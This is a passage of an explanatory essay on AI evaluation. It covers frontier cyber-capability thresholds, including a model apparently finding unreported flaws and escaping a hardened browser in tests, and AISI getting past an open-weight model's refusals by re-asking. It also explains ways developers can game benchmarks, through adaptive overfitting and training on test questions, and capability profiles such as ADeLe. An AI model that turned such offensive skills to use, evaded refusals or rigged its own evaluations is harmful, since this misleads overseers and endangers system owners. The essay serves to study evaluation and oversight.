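A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks. A model can also meet the definition by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The definition sets no percentage that a developer could stay just below.

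Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not conclusive, because the model might have seen the tested flaws during training. OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and initially restricted the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

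A developer can also hold a capability of this kind steady, in which case the limit may be working as intended. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The model improved on most practical work but could not chain attacks together as Claude Mythos 5 could. Anthropic could then give it safeguards that interrupt users 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Holding down the dangerous capability itself makes users safer, but holding down only a proxy, such as training compute, may not.

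Mowshowitz already thought Opus 5 was closer to Mythos 5 than to its predecessor on the dangerous tasks, and predicted that the approach would soon stop working. About two months later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card, although Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop new ways to attack.

Anthropic reached the same verdicts on weapons and AI research for Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the newer model as a major step better than Opus 5 and 40% cheaper to run. The verdicts may well be right both times, because CB-2 concerns a few very hard skills and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. But a yes-or-no threshold doesn't record how much closer a model has come to crossing it, or how many more people can afford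 to use the model. Mowshowitz accepted the verdicts on Opus 5 on the condition that somebody had confirmed that half the price and more speed don't change the answer.

Outside checks on these verdicts are limited. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's statement that external testing was "consistent" with its own conclusion is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that METR had verified compliance.

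Developers also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz describes the second change in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Previously, a model met the novel weapons threshold if it could significantly help people who want to build such weapons. Now it must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which is harder. In June, in the *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, the novel weapons threshold, but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards. That would seem to meet the earlier threshold as Mowshowitz reports it.

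The case for the revision is reasonable if a lack of expertise is what stops people from making novel weapons. Mowshowitz doubts this, because there are also many smaller obstacles that a model could help people overcome. Either way, a series of "not crossed" verdicts is informative only if the threshold has stayed the same.

These policies have still changed what companies do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says that its earlier thresholds led it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, but that other parts of the plan did not work out as hoped. A general capability score would have been much less useful for deciding which safeguard to build.

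### What falls between the domains

A list of limits covers only the domains on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber attacks out of its core threat models. Anthropic does test for them, and it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills, but it based that decision on its own judgement, not on a threshold in its policy. The system card for Opus 5.5 reports that a version with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The card's summary doesn't link this result to any threshold.

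Other gaps lie below the threshold in a listed domain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates research fully. Setting a threshold at double the old pace of research partly addresses this, but research at 1.9 times the old pace would still fall below the threshold and get almost as much done in a year as research at double the pace.

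Skills can also combine. Suppose an attack needs one step from each of three domains, the steps succeed independently, and each domain has a limit at a 70% success rate. A system that succeeds 69% of the time in all three domains is under every limit, yet it completes the whole attack 33% of the time. A system that succeeds 75% of the time in one domain and 20% in the other two exceeds one limit but completes the attack only 3% of the time. Testing whole attacks measures this combined ability better than testing each skill separately. AISI runs such tests in simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

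### How long a limit on closed models lasts

OpenAI can restrict Astra's cyber functions because it controls access to the model. Nobody can restrict an open-weight model this way after its release, because users keep their copies and can remove the safeguards. If open-weight models soon reach Astra's level, restrictions on closed models mainly give defenders more time.

AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse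 there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was released, so the four-to-seven-month range understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. The models' safeguards were little obstacle, since V4-Pro only occasionally refused a task and AISI got past this by asking again.

The estimate may not hold for the newest closed models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would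 make sense if the models Kimi K3 learned from refuse most requests for attacks, because their answers would then teach everyday skills much better than dangerous ones.

AISI also warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but that figure comes from other organisations' data and different tests. Although it is close to the cyber figure, that doesn't mean open-weight models are equally far behind in biology, for example, which AISI's comparison didn't test.

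## Whether publishing more scores prevents gaming

When a score leaves out an important quality, publishing another score for it makes that quality harder for developers to neglect. For example, an index that covers coding and mathematics could add reliability, and a safety policy with thresholds for weapons and hacking could add one for influence campaigns. But developers can also learn something about the test from each published result, and use it to raise their scores without improving their systems. The right number of scores depends on how many are needed to prevent neglect and how much each extra one helps developers game the test.

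### When a better score guarantees better quality

*Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in hospital ratings. When the healthcare provider Pacificare began rewarding hospitals for certain procedures in 2003, several qualities it didn't reward got worse. Rating agencies collect hundreds of metrics from each hospital but want to publish only a few scores, each a weighted sum of metrics. Kabra and colleagues calculate the smallest number of scores an agency can publish without encouraging hospitals to neglect some qualities in this way.

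They define two goals. A set of scores meets the *improvement objective* if a hospital whose scores have all risen or stayed level can't have got worse on any metric:

if S(f′) ≥ S(f), then f′ ≥ f

Here f and f′ are the hospital's metrics before and after a change, S turns metrics into published scores, and ≥ must hold for every entry in the list. The scores meet the *optimality objective* if, whenever no possible alternative dominates a hospital's scores, none dominates its metrics either.

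Suppose that death rates from pneumonia and COVID-19 always fall together, because the same patients are vulnerable to both. One score is then enough, since a hospital that improves on either metric must have improved on the other. Now suppose the metrics are pneumonia deaths and excessive antibiotic use, and that a hospital can reduce one only by increasing the other. No single score can meet the improvement objective, because any change that raises the score makes one of the metrics worse, so the agency has to publish both. No change will then improve both scores, so a hospital can never claim to have improved overall. It can still cut antibiotic use in a way that leads to more deaths, but the published scores will show the increase in deaths.

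In general, the number of scores needed is the number of independent ways the metrics can vary, plus one if no change improves all of them together. This assumes that the possible results fill a continuous range rather than isolated points. If ten metrics can all vary independently, the agency needs ten scores.

Some of these scores may need negative weights. Suppose there are four metrics, and the sum of the first and third always equals the sum of the second and fourth. Three scores are enough, but one of the three that Kabra and colleagues construct is (3f₁ + 3f₂ − f₃ − f₄) / 4. A hospital that improves its third and fourth metrics by a point each would lose half a point on this score. An agency that wants no score to fall when metrics improve needs four scores.

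AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But a gain in a single score guarantees general improvement only if the results are perfectly dependent, and even a high correlation falls short of that. A large gain can still be good evidence of general improvement. Suppose that results on two tests always stay within 2 points of each other. If their average rises by 1 point, one result could still have fallen by 1 point, but if the average rises by more than 2 points, both results must have gone up. However, the 2-point limit has to hold for every system that developers could build, and a developer who trains for one of the tests may well break it.

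The optimality objective is much easier to meet, because any weighted sum of all the metrics satisfies it if every weight is positive. No possible result can dominate the top-scoring one, since a dominating result would be at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and would therefore have a higher weighted sum.

An undominated result can still be bad. In the earlier example, system A scores 90 for research and 30 for writing, while system C scores 55 for both. With equal weights, a developer who replaces C with A raises the overall score from 55 to 60 but lowers writing by 25 points, and A is undominated. The developer who put all 100 units of effort into coding and mathematics also reached an undominated result, because moving any effort to reliability would have lowered the coding or mathematics score.

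Publishing ten scores helps only if readers keep them separate. If buyers average the ten, developers again have a reason to raise the average even if some scores fall. Kabra and colleagues also assume that the agency knows every metric exactly, and leave noisy data to future work. But benchmark scores are noisy, and developers can exploit the noise.

### Overfitting a test with secret answers

A benchmark estimates ability from a limited set of questions, so every score partly reflects luck. If developers repeatedly use their scores on the same test to decide what to submit next, they can end up selecting for luck. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, and it can happen even if the answers never leak.

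Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers and keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%. These lists average only 51.3%. The participant then answers each question the way most of the kept lists do and scores about 71%, because each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On new questions, the same method would score 50%.

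Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a defence in *The Ladder*. A leaderboard has to be accurate only about the best submission so far, so the Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the board can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions it receives. The best of the 1,000 random lists would score about 55%, so the participant would see a handful of changes instead of 1,000 scores, which is far too little information for the majority vote to work.

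On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions to a test of n questions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k, which raises this limit by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Little overfitting had occurred there, and the Ladder produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle had.

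Overfitting seems to have been mild elsewhere too. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions compared public leaderboard results with final results on separate data and found little evidence of severe overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for two long-used collections of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new photographs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that attacks like the majority vote work less well on questions with many possible answers, which is one reason reuse may do less harm than theory allows.

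Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best and ignore small differences, so they behave roughly as if the Ladder were in place.

### Why more weightings create more records

The Ladder works because a leaderboard with one ranking can have only a limited number of clear records. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi study what happens when a benchmark measures several criteria and users can weight them as they like. Their example has three systems, submitted in the order shown. The scores are error rates, so lower is better.

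| System | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First submitted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second submitted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third submitted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the board always weights the criteria equally, the third system sets no record, so the board reveals nothing new about it. If users can choose the weights, the third system beats both others by at least 0.3 when all the weight is on criterion 2. The board then has to report that result, which gives the developer more information about the test.

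*Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest sequence of systems in which each system beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With scores between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and one fixed weighting, it is 11, a starting point plus ten improvements. If users can judge systems by any one of ten criteria but can't combine them, it is 101. If they can combine the criteria in any proportions, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

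Allouah and Duchi use frontier capacity to work out how large a test set must be to report the best scores accurately in the worst case, when users may choose any weighting:

- For any fixed number of criteria, the size grows with log k, where k is again the number of submissions.
- Once the number of criteria is itself about log k, the size grows with √k.

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. A benchmark would need a test set that grows at about the rate of √k to score every submission accurately, so reporting only the records no longer allows a smaller test set. This can happen with a fairly small number of criteria, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 14, although the theorem leaves out a constant factor. The result holds even if the benchmark gives no scores and reveals only which system is approximately best under each weighting.

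### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

These results concern the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also tried an attack on saved results from four real benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They created thousands of *routers*, each of which randomly chose one of two language models to answer each question. The attacker kept the routers that seemed to do well and built a final router that followed the majority of them, much like the participant with random lists.

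The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's total score only if that score set a new record. Frontier feedback revealed a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission dominated that router. Allouah and Duchi then checked the results on questions the attacker had never used.

Frontier feedback roughly doubled the gap between the best published total and the best total on the unused questions. The 90th-percentile gap, averaged across the four benchmarks, was 8.36 points with frontier feedback and 4.14 points with scalar feedback. The final router never came first on the unused questions. It was a *false winner*, first on the reused questions but not on the unused ones, in 95% of trials with frontier feedback and 49% with scalar feedback.

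With scalar feedback, the 49% average rate of false winners covers large differences between benchmarks. On HELM Lite, a set of ten varied tests, scalar feedback produced false winners in 0.8% of trials and frontier feedback in 99.2%. On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback alone produced them in 56% to 76% of trials. Reporting only records therefore gives weak protection if the leaderboard includes records set by tiny margins. When Allouah and Duchi required each record to exceed the previous best by more than half a percentage point, false winners on the HELM Capabilities benchmark fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback, but only to 66.8% with frontier feedback.

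The attack shows that detailed feedback can distort a leaderboard, but not that it usually does. The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, nearly all of them random. By comparison, Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before Llama 4, each presumably an attempt at a better product. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which published comparisons guided later models, then check whether the gains persist on new questions. The reassuring studies of Kaggle and ImageNet don't answer this question because they mostly concern benchmarks with a single score.

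### Weighing neglect against overfitting

The two theories support opposite advice. Kabra and colleagues find that an agency often has to publish as many scores as there are independent metrics, while Allouah and Duchi find that each additional criterion can make the published scores less reliable. But neglect and overfitting do different kinds of harm. A developer who neglects reliability produces a less reliable system. Overfitting a reliability test raises the system's score without making it more reliable, which misleads buyers who trust the score and wastes developers' effort.

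The potential for overfitting depends on how many criteria a benchmark reports. Extra criteria protect against neglect when they cover something the benchmark didn't already measure. Adding reliability to an index of coding and mathematics adds only one criterion, but it gives developers a reason to work on something the index previously left out. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects adds 56 criteria but covers nothing new, so it does little to prevent neglect, though it may help a buyer who cares about law or medicine.

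A publisher choosing between one score and four that cover clearly different qualities seems to have strong reason to publish four. The evidence that developers exploit what a score leaves out is incomplete, but there is even less evidence that ordinary feedback causes severe overfitting. The choice is less clear for a benchmark that publishes dozens of closely related scores after every submission, particularly if developers can submit without limit.

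### Training on the test itself

Developers can also raise a score more directly, by including a benchmark's questions in a model's training data. Publishing results on many tasks makes this harder only if a developer would need to train on many of them to reach the top. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks each model would need to be trained on to reach the top under four ways of combining results. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else.

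| Rule for the ranking | Tasks needed on MMLU (57 subjects) | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The figures are for the median of 22 models on MMLU and of 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard. A model's *mean win rate* is the share of models it matches or beats on a task, averaged across tasks.

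A hypothetical example shows why the mean win rate is harder to game than the mean score. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of ten tasks and the leader scores 70%. The model trails by 200 points in total. If training on a task raises its score there to 100%, it gains 50 points per task and needs to train on four tasks to catch up. Now suppose the model beats half of the other models on every task and the leader beats 95% of them. Training on a task again adds 50 points, but the model's total win rate trails by 450, so it needs to train on nine tasks. A leader that is only slightly better than the rest can have a small lead in scores and a very large lead in win rate.

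Gordienko and colleagues also prove that choosing the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard for the mean win rate, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection against gaming in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for both benchmarks, and a developer doesn't need the set with the least effort anyway.

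The mean win rate also has a smaller advantage for models near the top, where gaming matters most. The median model is far from the top, and a developer with a mediocre model is unlikely to try to pass it off as the world's best. The share of models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer differs only slightly between methods. On BIG-Bench Hard, it is 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, and the last two figures are too close to rank. On MMLU, it is 14% under the mean and 5% under each of the other two, but with 22 models that means three models rather than one.

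Assuming perfect scores probably makes rigging look easier than it is, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly and make a model worse at other tasks. But practising on similar questions could improve results on many tasks at once, a possibility the calculation excludes.

The mean win rate also has a drawback. As Gordienko and colleagues found with averaged ranks, adding one model can reverse the order of two others. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different units. In 2025, its new edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores, partly because the win rate depended on which other models were in the comparison. The switch removed one source of instability but made the ranking easier to rig.

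### Ways to publish more and reveal less

Keeping questions secret makes it hard to train on them but does much less to prevent adaptive overfitting, because developers can learn from the scores alone. The private questions in the Intelligence Index therefore protect it mainly against leaks.

New questions help with both problems, since training on old questions or fitting them by luck doesn't improve results on questions written later. But good questions are expensive to write, and a new set can be harder or easier than the last, so scores from different years are hard to compare. It is cheaper to keep a second secret set and use it only to confirm new leaders. Kaggle does something similar by ranking participants at the end of a contest on data that the public leaderboard never used. The second set lasts longer if the organiser publishes only whether the lead held up. With many weightings,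 though, there may be many leaders to confirm.

Limiting feedback takes no extra work, but it makes the benchmark less useful. A developer who sees only scores that clearly beat the previous best can't tell whether a small change helped, and a buyer learns nothing about a cheap model that comes fifth. Participants can also get around the limit by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the Ladder needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

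An organiser could instead restrict the weightings. If the board reports only the best result on each criterion, frontier capacity grows linearly with the number of criteria instead of exponentially. The worst-case test set then reaches the √k scale only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Users would see the best coding score and the best mathematics score, but not how any one system does at both.

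Allouah and Duchi's own method, the *Frontier Ladder*, keeps more of this information. It stores a system's results only if they beat everything stored so far by a margin under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria, and it adds random noise to both the decision and the stored results. It has to check all permitted weightings, not only the one a user has just requested. Suppose the board holds a system with error rates of 0 and 1 on two criteria when another arrives with 1 and 0. If the method checked only the weighting of a current user who cares solely about the first criterion, it would reject the new system, even though that system is the best available for a user who cares only about the second.

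The Frontier Ladder needs a test set close to the smallest that any method could use when there are few criteria. If there are many criteria and users can weight them freely, it still needs a very large test set in the worst case, as any method would. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could keep the useful comparisons with test sets of realistic size.

Since developers prepare their models for tests, another approach is to give every model the same preparation. In earlier work, researchers trained each model on examples of a task before testing it, and rankings on related benchmarks then agreed much better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on this work with a method that gets similar agreement without needing a set of training examples. This suggests that some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from how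 familiar each model is with a type of task. Equal preparation is good for comparing what models could do after similar training, but a customer who buys a model as it is still needs to know how it performs without that training.

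## Capability profiles and how they are built

A *capability profile* lists a system's results on each dimension without adding them up. The profile alone doesn't show whether the system can do a particular job. To find out, a buyer has to compare it with a similar list of the job's *demand levels*, which are how much of each ability the job requires.

Suppose a task demands levels 3, 2 and 4 of three abilities, and a buyer can choose between two systems.

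| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task demands | 3 | 2 | 4 | |
| System A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| System B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |

A has the higher mean, but its third ability is one level below what the task demands. B meets every demand, so if the levels are firm limits, only B can do the task.

Under a *compensatory* rule, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. For example, a translator with a small vocabulary may work out unfamiliar words from context. Under a *non-compensatory* rule, the weakest ability determines overall performance. An interpreter who knows no Finnish can't translate a Finnish speech, however good her memory and delivery are.

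A exceeds the demands on two abilities, by 2 and 3 levels, and falls short by 1 on the third, for an average surplus of 1.33. B's average surplus is 0.67. A compensatory rule that averages the surpluses therefore favours A. It would favour A on any task that needs all three abilities, because both systems face the same demands, so under this rule a profile leads to the same choice as a single score. A profile can lead to a different choice if weak abilities count for more than strong ones, or if tasks differ in which abilities they need.

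### How ADeLe measures demands and abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, put tasks and systems on the same scales. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has five steps:

1. Choose the dimensions. ADeLe has 18: eleven general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five areas of knowledge, and two other sources of difficulty, *atypicality* (how unusual a question is) and *volume* (how much work it takes).
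2. Write a rubric for each dimension, with levels from 0 (the question doesn't need it) to 5+.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to every question. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings.
4. Test a system on the questions and plot its success rate at each demand level. The point for level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, uses only questions that demand 3 of logical reasoning and no more than 3 of anything else.
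5. Fit an S-shaped curve to the points. The system's ability is the area under the curve, which is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

A system with an ability of 4 therefore has about an even chance of answering a level-4 question correctly. System B would be far from certain to complete the task above, because its third ability only just matches the level the task demands.

On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school and level 5 to graduate study. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the other scales with a well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble if Anne moves it while Sally is away. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

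Atypicality and volume are included because a question can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to ability. A famous question may be easy because the model saw it during training. Getting all ten of ten simple additions right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth measure, *unguessability*, is how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

Demand levels can help explain why one model gets very different scores on tests that are supposed to measure the same skill. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning.

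| Benchmark | Score | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | 2, 1 and 0 on the three kinds of reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | About 4, sometimes 5, on some kinds of reasoning |

A researcher who tested this model only on GSM8K might conclude that it can reason, while one who used only OlymMATH Hard might conclude that it can't, because the two benchmarks place different levels of demand on the same abilities.

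Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They count a benchmark as *sensitive* to an ability if its questions' demand for that ability has an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is *specific* if the average demand for every unrelated ability is below 2. No benchmark did well on both. According to the ADeLe Team, nine of 14 benchmarks weren't sensitive to any of the dimensions they were supposed to measure. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning, for example, was sensitive to knowledge of the applied and social sciences instead. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. A logic test whose questions are all equally hard would fail on sensitivity even if it tested nothing but logic, though it would also be a poor way to find the difficulty at which a system starts to fail at logic.

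### How well demand levels predict success

A buyer would want to know whether a system will succeed at a task nobody has tested it on. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor of success for each of 15 language models. Each predictor was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and used only the 19 ratings of each question. They compared this approach with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used GloVe, an older way of turning words into numbers, and the other was a LLaMA language model with extra training for this purpose.

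Their main measure is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor rated success as more likely on a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than on a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | LLaMA | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | About the same | Not given here |
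| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | Lower | Lower |

On unfamiliar tasks, the demand ratings led LLaMA by only 0.02. Their advantage was clearer in *calibration*, which is how closely predicted success rates match actual ones. On familiar tasks, predicted and actual rates differed by an average of about 1 percentage point with demand ratings, compared with 3 for GloVe and 4 for LLaMA. The ratings also make a prediction easier to understand, since a user can see which demand is high.

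According to Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks; on unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC is 0.851. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

The experiment also supports the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because each predictor learned from a model's past results which demands tend to go with failure and didn't use the model's 18 ability levels. Zhou and colleagues say that users can predict success by comparing a profile with a task's demands, but that a trained predictor is the better option.

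### Newer models on the same scales

Unlike scores on Epoch AI's index, ADeLe scores don't change when new models are added to the comparison, which makes them convenient for tracking progress. A follow-up in 2026 covered 21 models and sorted the 18 dimensions into ten groups. The best scores rose in roughly a straight line over time in nearly every group, with no sign of levelling off. At least one model passed level 5 in each group. For volume, level 5 means work that would take a competent person at least 16 hours.

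The follow-up also compared models with 13- and 14-year-olds, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. It estimated the abilities of a pupil in the top fifth by assuming that such a pupil solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved, and no others. Models surpassed these estimates between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where a comparison was possible.

Scores above 5 are much less certain than lower ones. The battery contains no questions rated above 5, so the curves have no results to fit there. Zhou and colleagues anchor each curve by assuming zero success at level 20, and they give that point half of the total weight. For a model that still answers most level-5 questions correctly, the estimate depends heavily on the anchor. The follow-up also left out Anthropic's Claude models. All the questions were text that models answered without tools,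 so the results can't show that a system could complete a 16-hour office project.

### Measurement layouts

ADeLe estimates each ability separately, so it can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a system has an ability of 5 in logic and 2 in chemistry, and it fails a question that demands level 4 in logic and level 3 in chemistry. It probably failed because of its weak chemistry, but the failure lowers its measured success rate at level 4 of logic. ADeLe leaves the question out of the chemistry curve because it demands more logic than chemistry. A system with one serious weakness could therefore appear to have several mild ones.

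*Measurement layouts*, a method from Burden and colleagues, estimates all the abilities together. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a version in which the surplus on each ability that a task needs is

mₖ = cₖ − dₖ

where cₖ is the system's ability and dₖ is the task's demand. The chance of success is

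P(success) = σ(α + M)

where σ is the logistic function, α is a constant and M combines the surpluses. Prunty and colleagues combine them with a *soft minimum*:

M = −(1/τ) × log((e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τmₖ)) / K)

Here K is the number of abilities the task needs, and τ determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If τ is close to 0, M is the plain average of the surpluses, and if τ is very large, M is the smallest surplus. With α at 0, the two systems from the start have the following chances of success.

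| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average surplus (τ close to 0) | 79% | 66% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 51% | 63% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | 39% | 61% |
| Smallest surplus (τ very large) | 27% | 50% |

Researchers infer a system's abilities from its test results by looking for ability levels that would make its actual pattern of passes and failures likely. The method gives a range of plausible values for each ability, and the range is wide if the questions provide little information about that ability.

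In ordinary item response theory, difficulties come from the results of many systems. Here they come from the rubrics, so one system's results are enough to show its relative strengths and weaknesses, but not its overall level. This is because raising every ability by 1 and lowering α by 1 gives the same predictions. Prunty and colleagues solved this by estimating a single α shared by all their systems.

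Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after a test on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. The average correlation between true and estimated abilities rose from 0.79 with plain averaging to 0.84 at τ = 1. It was 0.85 at τ = 2, but the worst-estimated ability was estimated better at τ = 1. They used the same equations to generate and analyse the simulated results, so the test shows that the method works if real tasks follow those equations. They leave checking this to future work. In the example above, whether a buyer should choose A or B depends on the answer.

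### Matching systems to office work

Prunty and colleagues used this method in August 2026 to judge which AI systems suit which workplace activities. They started with 18 abilities, a different list from ADeLe's, and had two language models rate the demands of the questions. They dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings differed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because questions that demanded one ability often demanded certain others.

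Six systems from Google and OpenAI answered the 19,535 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average ability, 3.70, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 3.38. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini) averaged about 2.6 to 2.9. The largest difference was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language.

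To find out what the work requires, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six broad areas, from warehouses to customer service, and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five activities that mattered most in their job. For each activity, they picked five abilities for an imaginary robot helper and divided 100 points among them. Most activities depended on similar core abilities: planning, language, and memory for facts, skills and the current task. Activities involving other people gave more weight to social understanding.

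The suitability score is a weighted geometric mean of the system's abilities. On the logarithmic scale that the study uses for ability, this is

log suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where the weights w come from the employees' points and add up to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order of the other four varied a little. GPT-4o mini, for example, led that group for building rapport.

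The ranking based on an eight-part profile and data from 410 employees was thus almost the same as the ranking by average ability. This is partly because most activities had similar weights. The six systems also differed a lot in overall strength, since they included small, cheap models. A comparison of several leading models might depend more on the activity. The result also held when Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 activities under every rule they tried, and lost first place for administration only under the most extreme one.

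The larger problem is that the employees rated how important each ability is, which can differ from the level the work demands. Reading is essential to a warehouse worker who checks labels, but a low level is enough. The score doesn't include demand levels, so it can't show that a system falls short of one. With equal weights, system A would score 4.33 and system B 3.67, so A would rank first for a task it is likely to fail. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores compare systems and don't give a chance of success, and they suggest using them to decide which systems to try out first. To predict success, they would need to rate the demands of workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions.

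### Profiles that compare AI with people

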